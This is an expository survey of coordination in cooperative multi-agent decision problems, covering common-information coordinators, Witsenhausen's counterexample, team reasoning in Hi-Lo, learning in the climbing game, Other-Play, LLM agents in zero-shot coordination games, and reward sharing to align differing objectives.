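In practice, nobody has to play the coordinator, because all the agents know the common information and the model. Each can compute the same belief and prescriptions, provided they break ties the same way. Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Control Strategies in a Cooperative Multiagent MDP Problem*, describe the agents as "mere evaluators" of the prescriptions.

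How much work the method saves depends on how much the agents share. If the Dec-Tiger agents tell each other every sound one step late, each agent has at most one private sound at any time and therefore at most nine possible prescriptions. The coordinator then compares at most 81 pairs for each belief, however long the game has lasted. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing during play. It has 9 pairs of prescriptions to choose from at the first step, 81 at the second and 6,561 at the third. This makes 4,782,969 possible plans over the three steps, the same as the number of joint policies. The reduction still works, but it cannot remove the difficulty that Bernstein and colleagues identified.

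Sudhakara and colleagues let the agents decide when to share information. Each agent sees only its own local state, and either can start an exchange that reveals both states, but doing so carries a penalty in reward and the message may get lost. The coordinator first prescribes when to start an exchange, and then how to act. Agents can also learn from the absence of an exchange. If a robot's prescription is to call whenever its battery is low, its partner can infer from a step without a call that the battery is not low. In three-step Dec-Tiger, sharing every sound immediately raises the best total reward from 5.19 to 13.02, so sharing is worthwhile if the total penalty is at most 7.83.

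All of this takes for granted that agents report honestly, which a common reward gives them no reason to avoid.

### One player who forgets

Game theorists describe the same situation in terms of recall. A player has perfect recall if it never forgets anything it has observed or done. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) treats this as a property of each agent, and both Dec-Tiger agents can have it. But if the team counts as one player, that player has imperfect recall.

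Suppose one person plays both agents, but in each role remembers only the sounds they heard in that role. This person has only one objective and may have written an excellent plan in advance, but they still cannot use everything they have learned because they never remember it all at once.

This picture also explains why a team may need shared randomness against an opponent. Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can do as well by tossing a fresh coin at each decision as by randomly drawing a complete plan at the start. This equivalence fails with imperfect recall, so the matching-pennies team could guarantee itself more with a plan drawn in advance than with separate tosses.

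The virtual coordinator restores perfect recall. Common information only accumulates, so the coordinator never forgets what it has seen. Its prescriptions specify an action for each possible private observation, so it doesn't need to know which one a teammate received.

### Actions that double as signals

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem in which a team does best by using an action as a message. Saldi (2023), in *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces*, credits Witsenhausen's counterexample with showing how difficult such problems become when information is decentralised.

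A number x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and shifts it by u₁, which produces x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Controller 2 sees x₁ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and chooses u₂ to get as close to x₁ as it can. The team wants to minimise the expected value of

k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

The cost is quadratic, the equations are linear and the noise is normally distributed. When a single controller remembers everything it has seen, problems of this type have linear solutions, in which each action is a multiple of the controller's best estimate, so it was natural to expect a linear solution here too.

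When σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best linear plan has a cost of about 0.96. Linear plans do poorly whether Controller 1 leaves x₀ almost unchanged, so that Controller 2 has to guess a widely spread number through noise, or shrinks x₀ almost to zero, which adds a large control cost.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, Controller 1 moves every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative x₀ to −5. Controller 2 then only has to tell 5 from −5, which is easy when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The expected cost is about 0.40, nearly all of it from Controller 1's shifts. Controller 1 sends no message, but it chooses its action partly for what Controller 2 can infer from it.

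In a team problem, an action can therefore affect both the world and what teammates know. The coordinator's method accounts for both effects. A prescription for Controller 1 is a rule for turning x₀ into a shift, so choosing a prescription also means choosing how the shift encodes x₀. The coordinator's belief update depends on the prescriptions because the same action can reveal different information under different rules. If an agent's rule is to open a door after one sound and listen after another, anyone who sees the action can infer the sound, but if the rule is to listen in either case, the action reveals nothing about it.

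### When the rewards differ

When each agent has its own reward function, the Dec-POMDP becomes a partially observable stochastic game. Oliehoek and Amato note that the methods for computing probabilities still apply, but there is no longer an optimal joint policy.

Suppose that in three-step Dec-Tiger, Agent 2 loses an extra 300 whenever it opens the tiger's door itself, and Agent 1 does not share this loss. Compare the original plan with one in which Agent 2 always listens:

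| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both open after two matching sounds | 5.19 | −1.56 |
| Agent 1 opens after two matching sounds, Agent 2 always listens | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Agent 1 prefers the first plan and Agent 2 the second, so the coordinator has no single value to maximise.

Even if the coordinator settles on the first plan, Agent 2 has an incentive to deviate. After it hears two matching sounds, opening the door as prescribed brings it about 7.3 more of the original reward than listening would. But there is a 3 percent chance that the tiger is behind that door, so its extra expected loss is about 9.1, and it gains by listening instead. Agent 1 would not notice, because it cannot observe what Agent 2 does.

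A planner can look for a Nash equilibrium instead, but some of the simplest search methods stop working. When a team improves one agent's policy at a time, each change raises the common value, so the process must end if there are finitely many policies. With separate rewards, one agent's improvement can lower the other's payoff, and the two may keep reacting to each other forever. Checking every deterministic joint policy can also fail, because the only equilibria may involve randomness.

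Part of the common-information method still works without a shared objective. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) replaces the single coordinator with one for each player. Every coordinator sees the common information and chooses a prescription for its own player. The coordinators therefore play a game in which they all have the same information, even though the players do not. Under certain conditions, a planner can solve this game backwards from the last step, finding an equilibrium among the coordinators at each step instead of the maximum used in the team version.

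The most demanding condition is that the common belief must not depend on the strategies the players have used, so that a player who secretly changes strategy cannot make it false. In a team, the coordinator knows which prescriptions the agents are following because it chose them and no agent gains by departing from them, but in a game, a player may secretly follow a different rule. If the common belief depended on past strategies, the other players would then misinterpret what they see, and any calculation based on that belief would be based on a false one.

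Some realistic games meet this condition. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues prove that it holds when players share all their observations and actions one step late, but it fails in general when the delay is longer. It also holds in games where one player alone controls the state, shares its observations immediately or one step late, and receives the other player's observations after any fixed delay. For games outside these classes, *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) uses perfect Bayesian equilibria, which specify the players' beliefs as well as their strategies.

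*Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) shows that certain games with linear equations and normal noise have exactly one common information based Markov perfect equilibrium. These games may also have other Nash equilibria, which the method does not find.

An opposing team can also make the computational problem harder. In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) studied games between two teams with opposed interests. They proved that deciding whether one team has a strategy with a positive expected reward is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a guess-and-check procedure can solve in exponential time if it can call a solver for NP problems. Without opponents, the procedure only has to guess a joint policy and compute its value. With an opposing team, it must also check the guessed strategy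 against every possible reply, and it uses the NP solver to search for a reply that defeats the strategy.

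## Choosing the same plan without being told

The two crate robots could earn 10 by pushing from either side, so they had to choose between two equally good plans. Teammates can also fail to coordinate when one joint action is clearly best. In a game that economists call Hi-Lo, two players who cannot talk each choose High or Low. The common reward is 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently.

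Both choosing High is an equilibrium, as every team-optimal plan is. But both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Let p be the probability that the partner chooses High. High is then worth 10p and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better when p is above 1/11. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability exactly 1/11. It is worth 10/11 on average, slightly less than settling on Low.)

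### When every equilibrium is optimal

Some teams cannot get stuck in this way. Radner's 1962 article gave conditions under which a joint policy that no member can improve alone is also the best for the team. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state the theorem in terms of a cost that the team wants to minimise. It covers static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. The conditions are that:

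- the cost is convex and differentiable in all the members' actions taken together;
- the expected cost has a finite lower bound, and stays finite under small changes to the joint policy in question;
- the joint policy is stationary, meaning that, given what each member observes, the expected cost has zero slope in that member's own action.

Such a joint policy is team-optimal. When actions can vary freely, every equilibrium is stationary, so under these conditions every equilibrium is optimal.

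For example, suppose two workers hold the ends of a beam at heights x and y, and want it level at height 0. Let the penalty be 3(x − y)² + (x + y)². If both hold their ends at height 1, the penalty is 4. Worker 1 can lower it to 3 by moving to 1/2, even though this tilts the beam. Each worker's best reply is always half the other's height, so if they take turns adjusting, both heights approach 0, the only equilibrium.

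Now let the cost be 3|x − y| + |x + y|. This is still convex but has a kink wherever the two heights are equal. With both ends at height 1, the cost is 2, and a worker who lowers one end by a small distance d raises the cost to 2 + 2d. Neither worker can reduce the cost alone, although it would be 0 if both moved to height 0.

Hi-Lo fails the convexity condition because its players have no action halfway between High and Low. Letting them choose High with probabilities p and q does not help, because a payoff must be concave to meet the condition, and the expected payoff 10pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) is not. The theorem does not cover Witsenhausen's problem because Controller 1's action changes what Controller 2 observes. Sanjari and Yüksel also warn against relying on equilibrium in a team with infinitely many members and an average cost. No finite group of members can change that average, so a joint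 policy can be far from optimal even when no member can improve it by deviating alone.

### "What should we do?"

High seems the obvious choice in Hi-Lo, but it is surprisingly hard to derive from individual reasoning. A player looking for a best reply should choose High if her partner is likely enough to choose it. Her partner should do so if he thinks she is likely enough to choose High, which depends on what she expects of him, and so on. Knowing that both players are rational does not end the regress, since two rational players who each expect Low will both choose it.

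The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach argued that people solve the problem by reasoning as members of a team. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what my partner will do?" She compares the joint actions, finds that both choosing High is best, and does her part.

Defenders of individual reasoning have tried to justify choosing High without this step. One suggestion is that a player with no idea what her partner will do should treat both actions as equally likely, which makes High worth 5 and Low worth 0.5. But this treats the partner as choosing at random, when the puzzle is about two people who both reason. Another suggestion, developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, is to add a principle that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. This principle selects High, but a critic can ask why a player should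 follow it unless she already expects her partner to.

Critics can raise a similar question about team reasoning. A player who is certain that her partner will choose Low gets 0 if she does her part of the best plan, so she seems to need assurance that her partner also reasons as a team member. Bacharach's theory allows for this doubt by supposing that each player independently reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the expected payoff is 10w² + (1 − w)², and if they choose Low it is 1. High is therefore the better plan when w is above 2/11. The team reasoner still needs a belief about her partner, but it is about how he reasons rather than what he expects her to do, so the regress does not start again.

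A more practical objection to team reasoning is that "what should we do?" can have several equally good answers. If both ways of matching gave a reward of 10, players using team reasoning would know to match but not which action to choose.

### Communication, convention and learning

Boutilier proposed that agents facing such ties could communicate, follow a convention or learn from repeated play.

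Communication is the most direct remedy, but it requires a channel, a common language, and a rule for resolving conflicting proposals. If the crate robots each choose a side at random and announce it at the same moment, they disagree half the time. They could agree in advance to follow Robot 1's proposal, but that agreement is itself a convention.

A convention, such as driving on the right, is a rule that narrows the choices to a single joint action. Boutilier suggested giving every agent the same ordering of the agents and of their actions. If "left" comes before "right", both crate robots choose left without exchanging messages. The method works for any number of ties if the agents use the same labels. If two robots faced each other across the crate and each called its own left "left", they would push from different sides.

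Agents that meet repeatedly can learn a convention instead. In fictitious play, each agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities and chooses a best reply to them. If the crate robots choose at random whenever they are indifferent, they will eventually push from the same side. Each success then gives both robots more reason to expect that side again.

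The same process can also reinforce a bad equilibrium. A Hi-Lo player whose partner has chosen High once in twenty rounds estimates p at 1/20, which is below the threshold of 1/11, and so chooses Low. That choice adds another Low to the partner's count of the player's moves.

### Learners that settle for less

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that also have to discover the payoffs. Their agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of what each action earns and moves it a little towards each new reward. They first explored at random, then increasingly chose the actions with the best estimates. Some, called independent learners, tracked only their own actions, while joint-action learners estimated the value of every joint action and counted their partner's choices.

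In a game with two equally good ways to match, both kinds of learner coordinated quickly, and the independent learners reached each equilibrium in about half of the trials. The climbing game was much harder:

| | B: X | B: Y | B: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A: Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is for both to choose X. But while B still chooses at random, X earns A an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. Y averages about −7.7 and Z about 3.7. Z is also the only action with a positive average for B, according to the calculations in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

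Both agents therefore began by choosing Z, which earned them 5. Y earns 6 when B chooses it and A chooses Z, but B had a reason to switch to Y only after A had almost stopped exploring. If A divides its remaining choices equally between X and Y, Y becomes better for B when A chooses Z more than 92 percent of the time. Once B had switched, A could earn 7 by also choosing Y, though a similar calculation shows that this is worth the risk only once B chooses Y about 95 percent of the time. Both agents then kept choosing Y, earning 7. An agent that tries X alone from there gets −30, and the chance that both try X at the same time shrinks as they explore less.

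Claus and Boutilier argued that, under certain conditions on learning and exploration, their learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Two methods in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* did worse, stopping at a payoff of 5, where the players are not in equilibrium because B could get 6 by switching. The climbing game also shows a weakness in one defence of individual reasoning in Hi-Lo. A player who treats her partner's actions as equally likely picks High in Hi-Lo, but in the climbing game she picks Z even if she knows every payoff.

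Claus and Boutilier tried to counter this caution with optimism. Their test game had two joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty if the agents aimed for different 10s. The larger the penalty, the less often ordinary learners reached a 10. Agents that judged each action by its best possible result did badly, because both 10s looked equally good and the agents could not agree on one. Joint-action learners that weighted this best result by the estimated chance that their partner would choose the matching action reached a 10 every time.

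Researchers still use the climbing game to test new methods. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) included it among the 25 tasks on which they tested nine algorithms in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. *QSIM* (2026) notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer outcomes or fail to stabilise at 11.

Agents that have learned together can also fail to coordinate in unfamiliar situations. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for starting positions where agents trained on the same reward give different estimates of how much of it they can still earn. If one agent's estimate is 100 and the other's is 20, they probably have different plans. In most of the configurations tested, choosing such positions exposed more low-scoring episodes than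 random or genetic search did. But a low score does not prove that the agents chose incompatible actions, since one of them may have played badly.

### Partners trained apart

Agents that learn together can adjust to each other, but two companies' self-driving cars may have to coordinate the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) called this problem zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The agents know that they share a reward, but they prepare separately and cannot adapt to each other before they play.

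In one illustration, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A team that trains together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1 every time. But strangers can't tell those nine apart, so if each picks one of them, they match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pick the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they earn 0.9 every time.

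The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which a designer trains both members together to maximise their expected reward J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, maximises instead the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine identical levers. A random shuffle turns the partner's favourite among the nine into any of them with equal probability, so a plan to pull that lever scores 1/9. The odd lever always stays where it is, so a plan to pull it scores 0.9.

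Other-Play resembles team reasoning, applied to choosing a learning rule instead of an action. Hu and colleagues imagine several independent designers and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" They prove that with two designers, if one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other pair of rules yields a higher reward. The proof assumes that states and actions have no meaningful labels. This assumption holds for two agents that see only nine identical levers, but not for two friends who lose each other in New York and may both think of the same landmark.

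In the lever experiment, self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, while Other-Play agents earned 0.9 in both settings. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) leads agents to the same choice as Other-Play by building the symmetry into the neural network, so that an agent cannot favour any one of the nine levers.

Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so during training each agent saw its own random recolouring of the cards. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method and compared how they scored with the partner they had trained with and with agents from other training runs:

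| Training method | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Scores with familiar partners hardly differ, so a designer who looked only at those would miss the problem. The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its unfamiliar partner understood it as "play your second card". Card prediction trains an agent to predict whether its cards are safe to play or discard. It helped more on its own than Other-Play did, probably because it ties play more closely to the actual cards.

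The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The test was small, and Hu and colleagues called its results preliminary.

Other-Play does not remove every tie. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game with two identical levers and two rounds, in which each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Both players must choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan guarantees a second match, and relabelling the levers does not turn one plan into the other, so both are optimal under Other-Play. But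 if one designer's agent learns to repeat and another's learns to switch, the two will always fail in the second round after matching in the first.

### Language models as strangers

Language models read descriptions of a game in words, so they have the labels that Other-Play leaves out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these labels help them coordinate, using nine small cooperative problems and two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the description and chooses one move at a time, while a code agent writes a program that covers both players' roles. The instructions told the agents that they would be paired with independently produced partners and should aim for a high score in those pairings.

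In Cat & Dog, the problem they studied most closely, Alice sees a cat or a dog on her side of a wall. She can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off without penalty, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Unless she ends the game, Bob then guesses the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for a reward of 0.5. Alice and Bob always receive the same reward.

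If the players agree that light means cat, or that light means dog, they always earn 10. Without such an agreement, Alice can guarantee 5 by removing the wall, if Bob then names the animal he sees. If she uses the light instead, and Bob reads it as she intended with probability q, the expected reward is 20q − 10, so using the light is better than removing the wall only if q is above 3/4.

Five models each wrote six of the code agents: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers averaged the results of 100 games for each pairing. They then repeated the test with a shared set of written principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under this definition, agents should avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning they could just as well reverse.

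| Who plays the two roles | Without shared principles | With shared principles |
|---|---|---|
| One program plays both | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without the principles, programs from different models would have done better if Alice had always ended the game immediately for a reward of 1. Many relied on an ordering, much as Boutilier had suggested, but not the same one. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so light meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so darkness meant cat. Alphabetical order can also depend on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

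Text agents made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, recognised that any convention would be arbitrary, and still used the light to mean cat because that seemed the usual reading. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. The agents did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time without this instruction, but only about 5 percent of the time with it. Otherwise, the instructed agent turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

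More reasoning helped some models and not others. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74 percent of the time at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6 to 11 percent. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, almost always removed the wall in the original version of the game.

Labels did help in some of the other problems. In a version of a small card game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all of them matched the letters and numbers in the same order. In another game, Alice should jump only if Bob will release a trampoline and not a tiger. Ordinary learning algorithms tend to settle on the equilibrium of never jumping and never pulling the lever, but several language models found the better plan by considering what would happen if both players changed their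 behaviour.

But a label can also conflict with the payoffs. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever was labeled "big red arrow". A team reasoner who looked only at the payoffs would choose the higher-paying lever, as in Hi-Lo. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either choice would work if everyone made it. With the shared principles, the models consistently chose the lever worth 1.01, even though the principles did not explain how to weigh labels against payoffs.

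Text agents followed the principles more reliably than code agents. In a further test of Cat & Dog with four models, every pairing of text agents scored 5 in every game. For code agents, the principles made little difference outside Cat & Dog and the lever game with the arrow.

The principles also made text agents too cautious when they had time to build a convention. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, playing safe every time earns 50. If the players guess in the first round, they learn whether they read the signal the same way and can then earn 90 over the other nine rounds. Even if the first guess is wrong, they finish with 80. Without the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, pairs of both models played safe in every round and earned 50.

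## How far objectives can differ before the team plan fails

The players in Hi-Lo and Cat & Dog can miss the best outcome even though their payoffs are identical. If teammates' payoffs differ, one of them may also gain by deviating from the team's best plan. Whether a teammate gains depends on how much the payoffs differ and how much the team would lose from the deviation.

### The common part and the opposed part

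In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

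Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write any two-player game as the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If A and B are the two players' payoffs, each player receives (A + B)/2 in the team game. In the zero-sum game, Player 1 receives (A − B)/2 and Player 2 receives the negative of that. For the prisoner's dilemma, the split is:

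| Joint action | Common part | Opposed part for Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Only Player 1 cooperates | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Only Player 1 defects | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

A player who defects lowers the common part by 0.5 but gains 1.5 from the opposed part, for a net gain of 1. If the opposed part were a third as large, the two effects would cancel, so neither player would gain by defecting.

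Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what each player should receive when the two can make binding agreements and pay each other. A player's coco value (short for cooperative–competitive value) is the highest payoff in the team game plus the amount that player can guarantee in the zero-sum game. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If Vendor 2 went to the airport instead, their total would reach its maximum of $680, and half of that, $340, is the common part. The zero-sum game is worth $100 to Vendor 1 and −$100 to Vendor 2, so their coco values are $440 and $240. Vendor 1 would earn $600 alone at the beach and pay Vendor 2 $160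 for going to the airport.

The split makes sense only if both payoffs are on the same scale. Two trash robots with payoffs u and 3u + 5 have the same objective, but when both go to the large can they receive 10 and 35, so the formula gives Robot 1 an opposed part of −12.5. Converting Robot 2's payoffs back to u makes the opposed part zero. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by measuring both payoffs in money.

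### How much a small difference can matter

Suppose that each agent's payoff uᵢ is always within d of a common payoff V, and that π* is the joint policy with the highest expected V. If agent i switches alone to another policy πᵢ′, then

uᵢ(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ V(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) + d ≤ V(π*) + d ≤ uᵢ(π*) + 2d.

The first and last steps hold because uᵢ and V differ by at most d, and the middle step holds because no joint policy has a higher V than π*. So no agent can gain more than 2d by leaving the team's best plan. This is true for any number of agents, even if they have private observations.

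If an agent's payoffs differ from the common ones by at most d, it gains nothing by abandoning the plan on its own when doing so lowers the common payoff by at least 2d. When both trash robots go to the large can, a robot that switches alone lowers the common payoff from 10 to 2, so going there together would still be an equilibrium if each robot's payoffs differed from the common ones by up to 4 in every cell. But if switching lowered the common payoff by only 0.1, a difference of just over 0.05 could make it worthwhile for the agent.

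By the same reasoning, a single agent that leaves π* for its own benefit lowers the common payoff by less than 2d. But the losses can add up if agents keep responding to each other's changes.

The traveller's dilemma is an extreme case of a small difference between objectives causing a large loss. Two travellers each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus a bonus (say 2) for the traveller who named it and minus the same amount for the other. If the lower number is taken as the common reward, each traveller's payoff is always within 2 of it. If both say 100, either can gain 1 by saying 99. The other can then do better by saying 98, and so on down. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give the only equilibrium without randomisation as 2 for both travellers, so each receives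 98 less than if both had said 100.

In a problem with many steps, the differences also add up over time. If an agent's reward is within d of the common reward at every step, its discounted total is within d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ) of the common total. It can therefore gain at most 2d/(1 − γ) by leaving the plan, which is 10 when d = 0.05 and γ = 0.99.

An agent can gain the full 10 in some problems. Suppose two routes both earn the team 1 per step, and the plan sends Robot 1 along the first route forever. If Robot 1's own reward is 0.95 on the first route and 1.05 on the second, it gains 0.1 per step by switching, or 10 in total. This is a tenth of the team's total of 100, the same proportion as on a single step. But a longer horizon matters if Robot 1 loses reward once when it leaves the plan. It would give up 5 to reach the second route if it could stay there, but not for a single step.

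### Giving each agent a share of the team's payoff

A designer can bring objectives closer by replacing each agent's payoff with a blend of its own payoff and the team's average:

(1 − w)uᵢ + w × (average payoff of all agents).

Each agent's reward combines its own payoff, with weight 1 − w, and the average payoff of all the agents, with weight w. With w = 0, each agent cares only about its own payoff, and with w = 1, all the agents have a common reward. In a two-player game, each player's payoff is the sum of a common part, which is the average of the two payoffs, and an opposed part, which is the player's difference from that average. Blending leaves the common part unchanged and multiplies the opposed part by 1 − w.

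In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 2 from cooperating and 3(1 − w) + 1.5w = 3 − 1.5w from defecting. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when w reaches 2/3. At exactly 2/3, both players are indifferent between their actions, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Apt and Schäfer measure the same thing on a different scale. They add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then pays 2 + 4α and defecting pays 3 + 3α, so the level is 1. In a game with n players, a level of α corresponds to a weight of

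w = αn/(1 + αn),

which is 2/3 for two players and α = 1.

The selfishness level is the largest ratio of what a player would gain by leaving the best outcome to what the group as a whole would lose. If several outcomes are best, the level is the lowest that any of them gives, excluding those that a player would leave for another equally good outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, a player gains 1 by saying 99 and the total falls from 200 to 198, so the level is 1/2, and so is the corresponding w.

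Larger groups may need a weight w close to 1. Suppose n people can each put money into a fund, which someone doubles and divides equally among them. Each dollar put in costs its contributor 1 − 2/n dollars and raises the average payoff by only 1/n dollars. By Apt and Schäfer's formula, everyone contributes in equilibrium if w is at least 2/3 in a group of four, 8/9 in a group of ten and 98/99 in a group of a hundred.

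Some games have an infinite selfishness level, so only a fully common reward makes the best outcome an equilibrium. In one version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a share of a resource and receives that share times the fraction left. The total payoff is highest when the players together take half. Near that point, a player who takes slightly more gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the group loses in proportion to the square of that amount. However large α is, a player therefore benefits from a small enough increase.

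Two selfish players would each take 1/3 of the resource and together still receive 89 percent of the best possible total. With w = 2/3, they would each take 2/7 and together receive 98 percent. Under the selfishness level, any shortfall counts as a failure, so a designer who can accept a small loss may need much less sharing than that measure suggests.

### When self-interest serves the team anyway

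Agents that pursue different payoffs can still do what is best for the team. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) studies when this happens in one-shot problems without randomness, where each member chooses how much of something to do. The team has a convex cost to minimise, and each member has its own cost.

Radner's theorem covers the case in which all members have the team's cost function. Xu and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is also team-optimal if any change by one member alone alters that member's cost and the team's cost by the same amount. Such a problem is a potential game, the kind Ui studied, and the team's cost function is called the potential.

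The result depends on the potential being the team's own cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defecting always gains 1, so the number of defectors is a potential and this is also a potential game. The players behave like a team whose common reward is the number of defectors, and they maximise it by both defecting. Their shared potential therefore differs greatly from their welfare. Apt and Schäfer prove that every potential game with finitely many joint actions has a finite selfishness level, so some weight w below 1 would make a best outcome stable.

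Xu and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for every equilibrium to be team-optimal when each member chooses a single number. At every equilibrium, each member must either be unable to change the team's cost, to a first approximation, by a tiny change in its action, or be at a limit of its range where moving away from that limit would raise both its own cost and the team's.

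For example, suppose two firms send amounts x and y of freight down the same road, each between 0 and 1. The first firm's profit is 3x − x² − x(x + y), where the last term is the cost of congestion, and the second firm's profit has the same form. Each firm ignores the congestion it causes the other, so both send 0.6 and their combined profit is 1.44. If both sent 0.5, it would be 1.50. But if a rule limited each firm to 0.4, both would send 0.4, which would also be the best they could do together under the rule, because sending less would lower both a firm's own profit and the combined profit.

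Xu and colleagues also bound the distance between an equilibrium and the team optimum. The bound is ξ/κ, where κ measures how sharply the team's cost curves, and ξ grows with the differences between the members' preferences and the team's and with the effects on others that each member ignores. The two firms value freight as the team does, so only the ignored congestion contributes to ξ. The bound is about 0.71, while the actual distance, between (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), is about 0.14. A planner can calculate the bound without finding the equilibrium, but it may greatly overstate the distance.

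### Whether learners reach the plan

As in Hi-Lo, a team plan can be stable without being the one that agents learn. Apt and Schäfer use a similar game, whose selfishness level is 0, to show that sharing payoffs cannot remove such a bad equilibrium, because the players' payoffs are already the same.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests how much learning agents must share their rewards to resolve a social dilemma. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest s that resolves the dilemma. This level can't be lower than 1/n, the value at which all n agents receive the same reward. In terms of the earlier blend, s = 1 − w + w/n.

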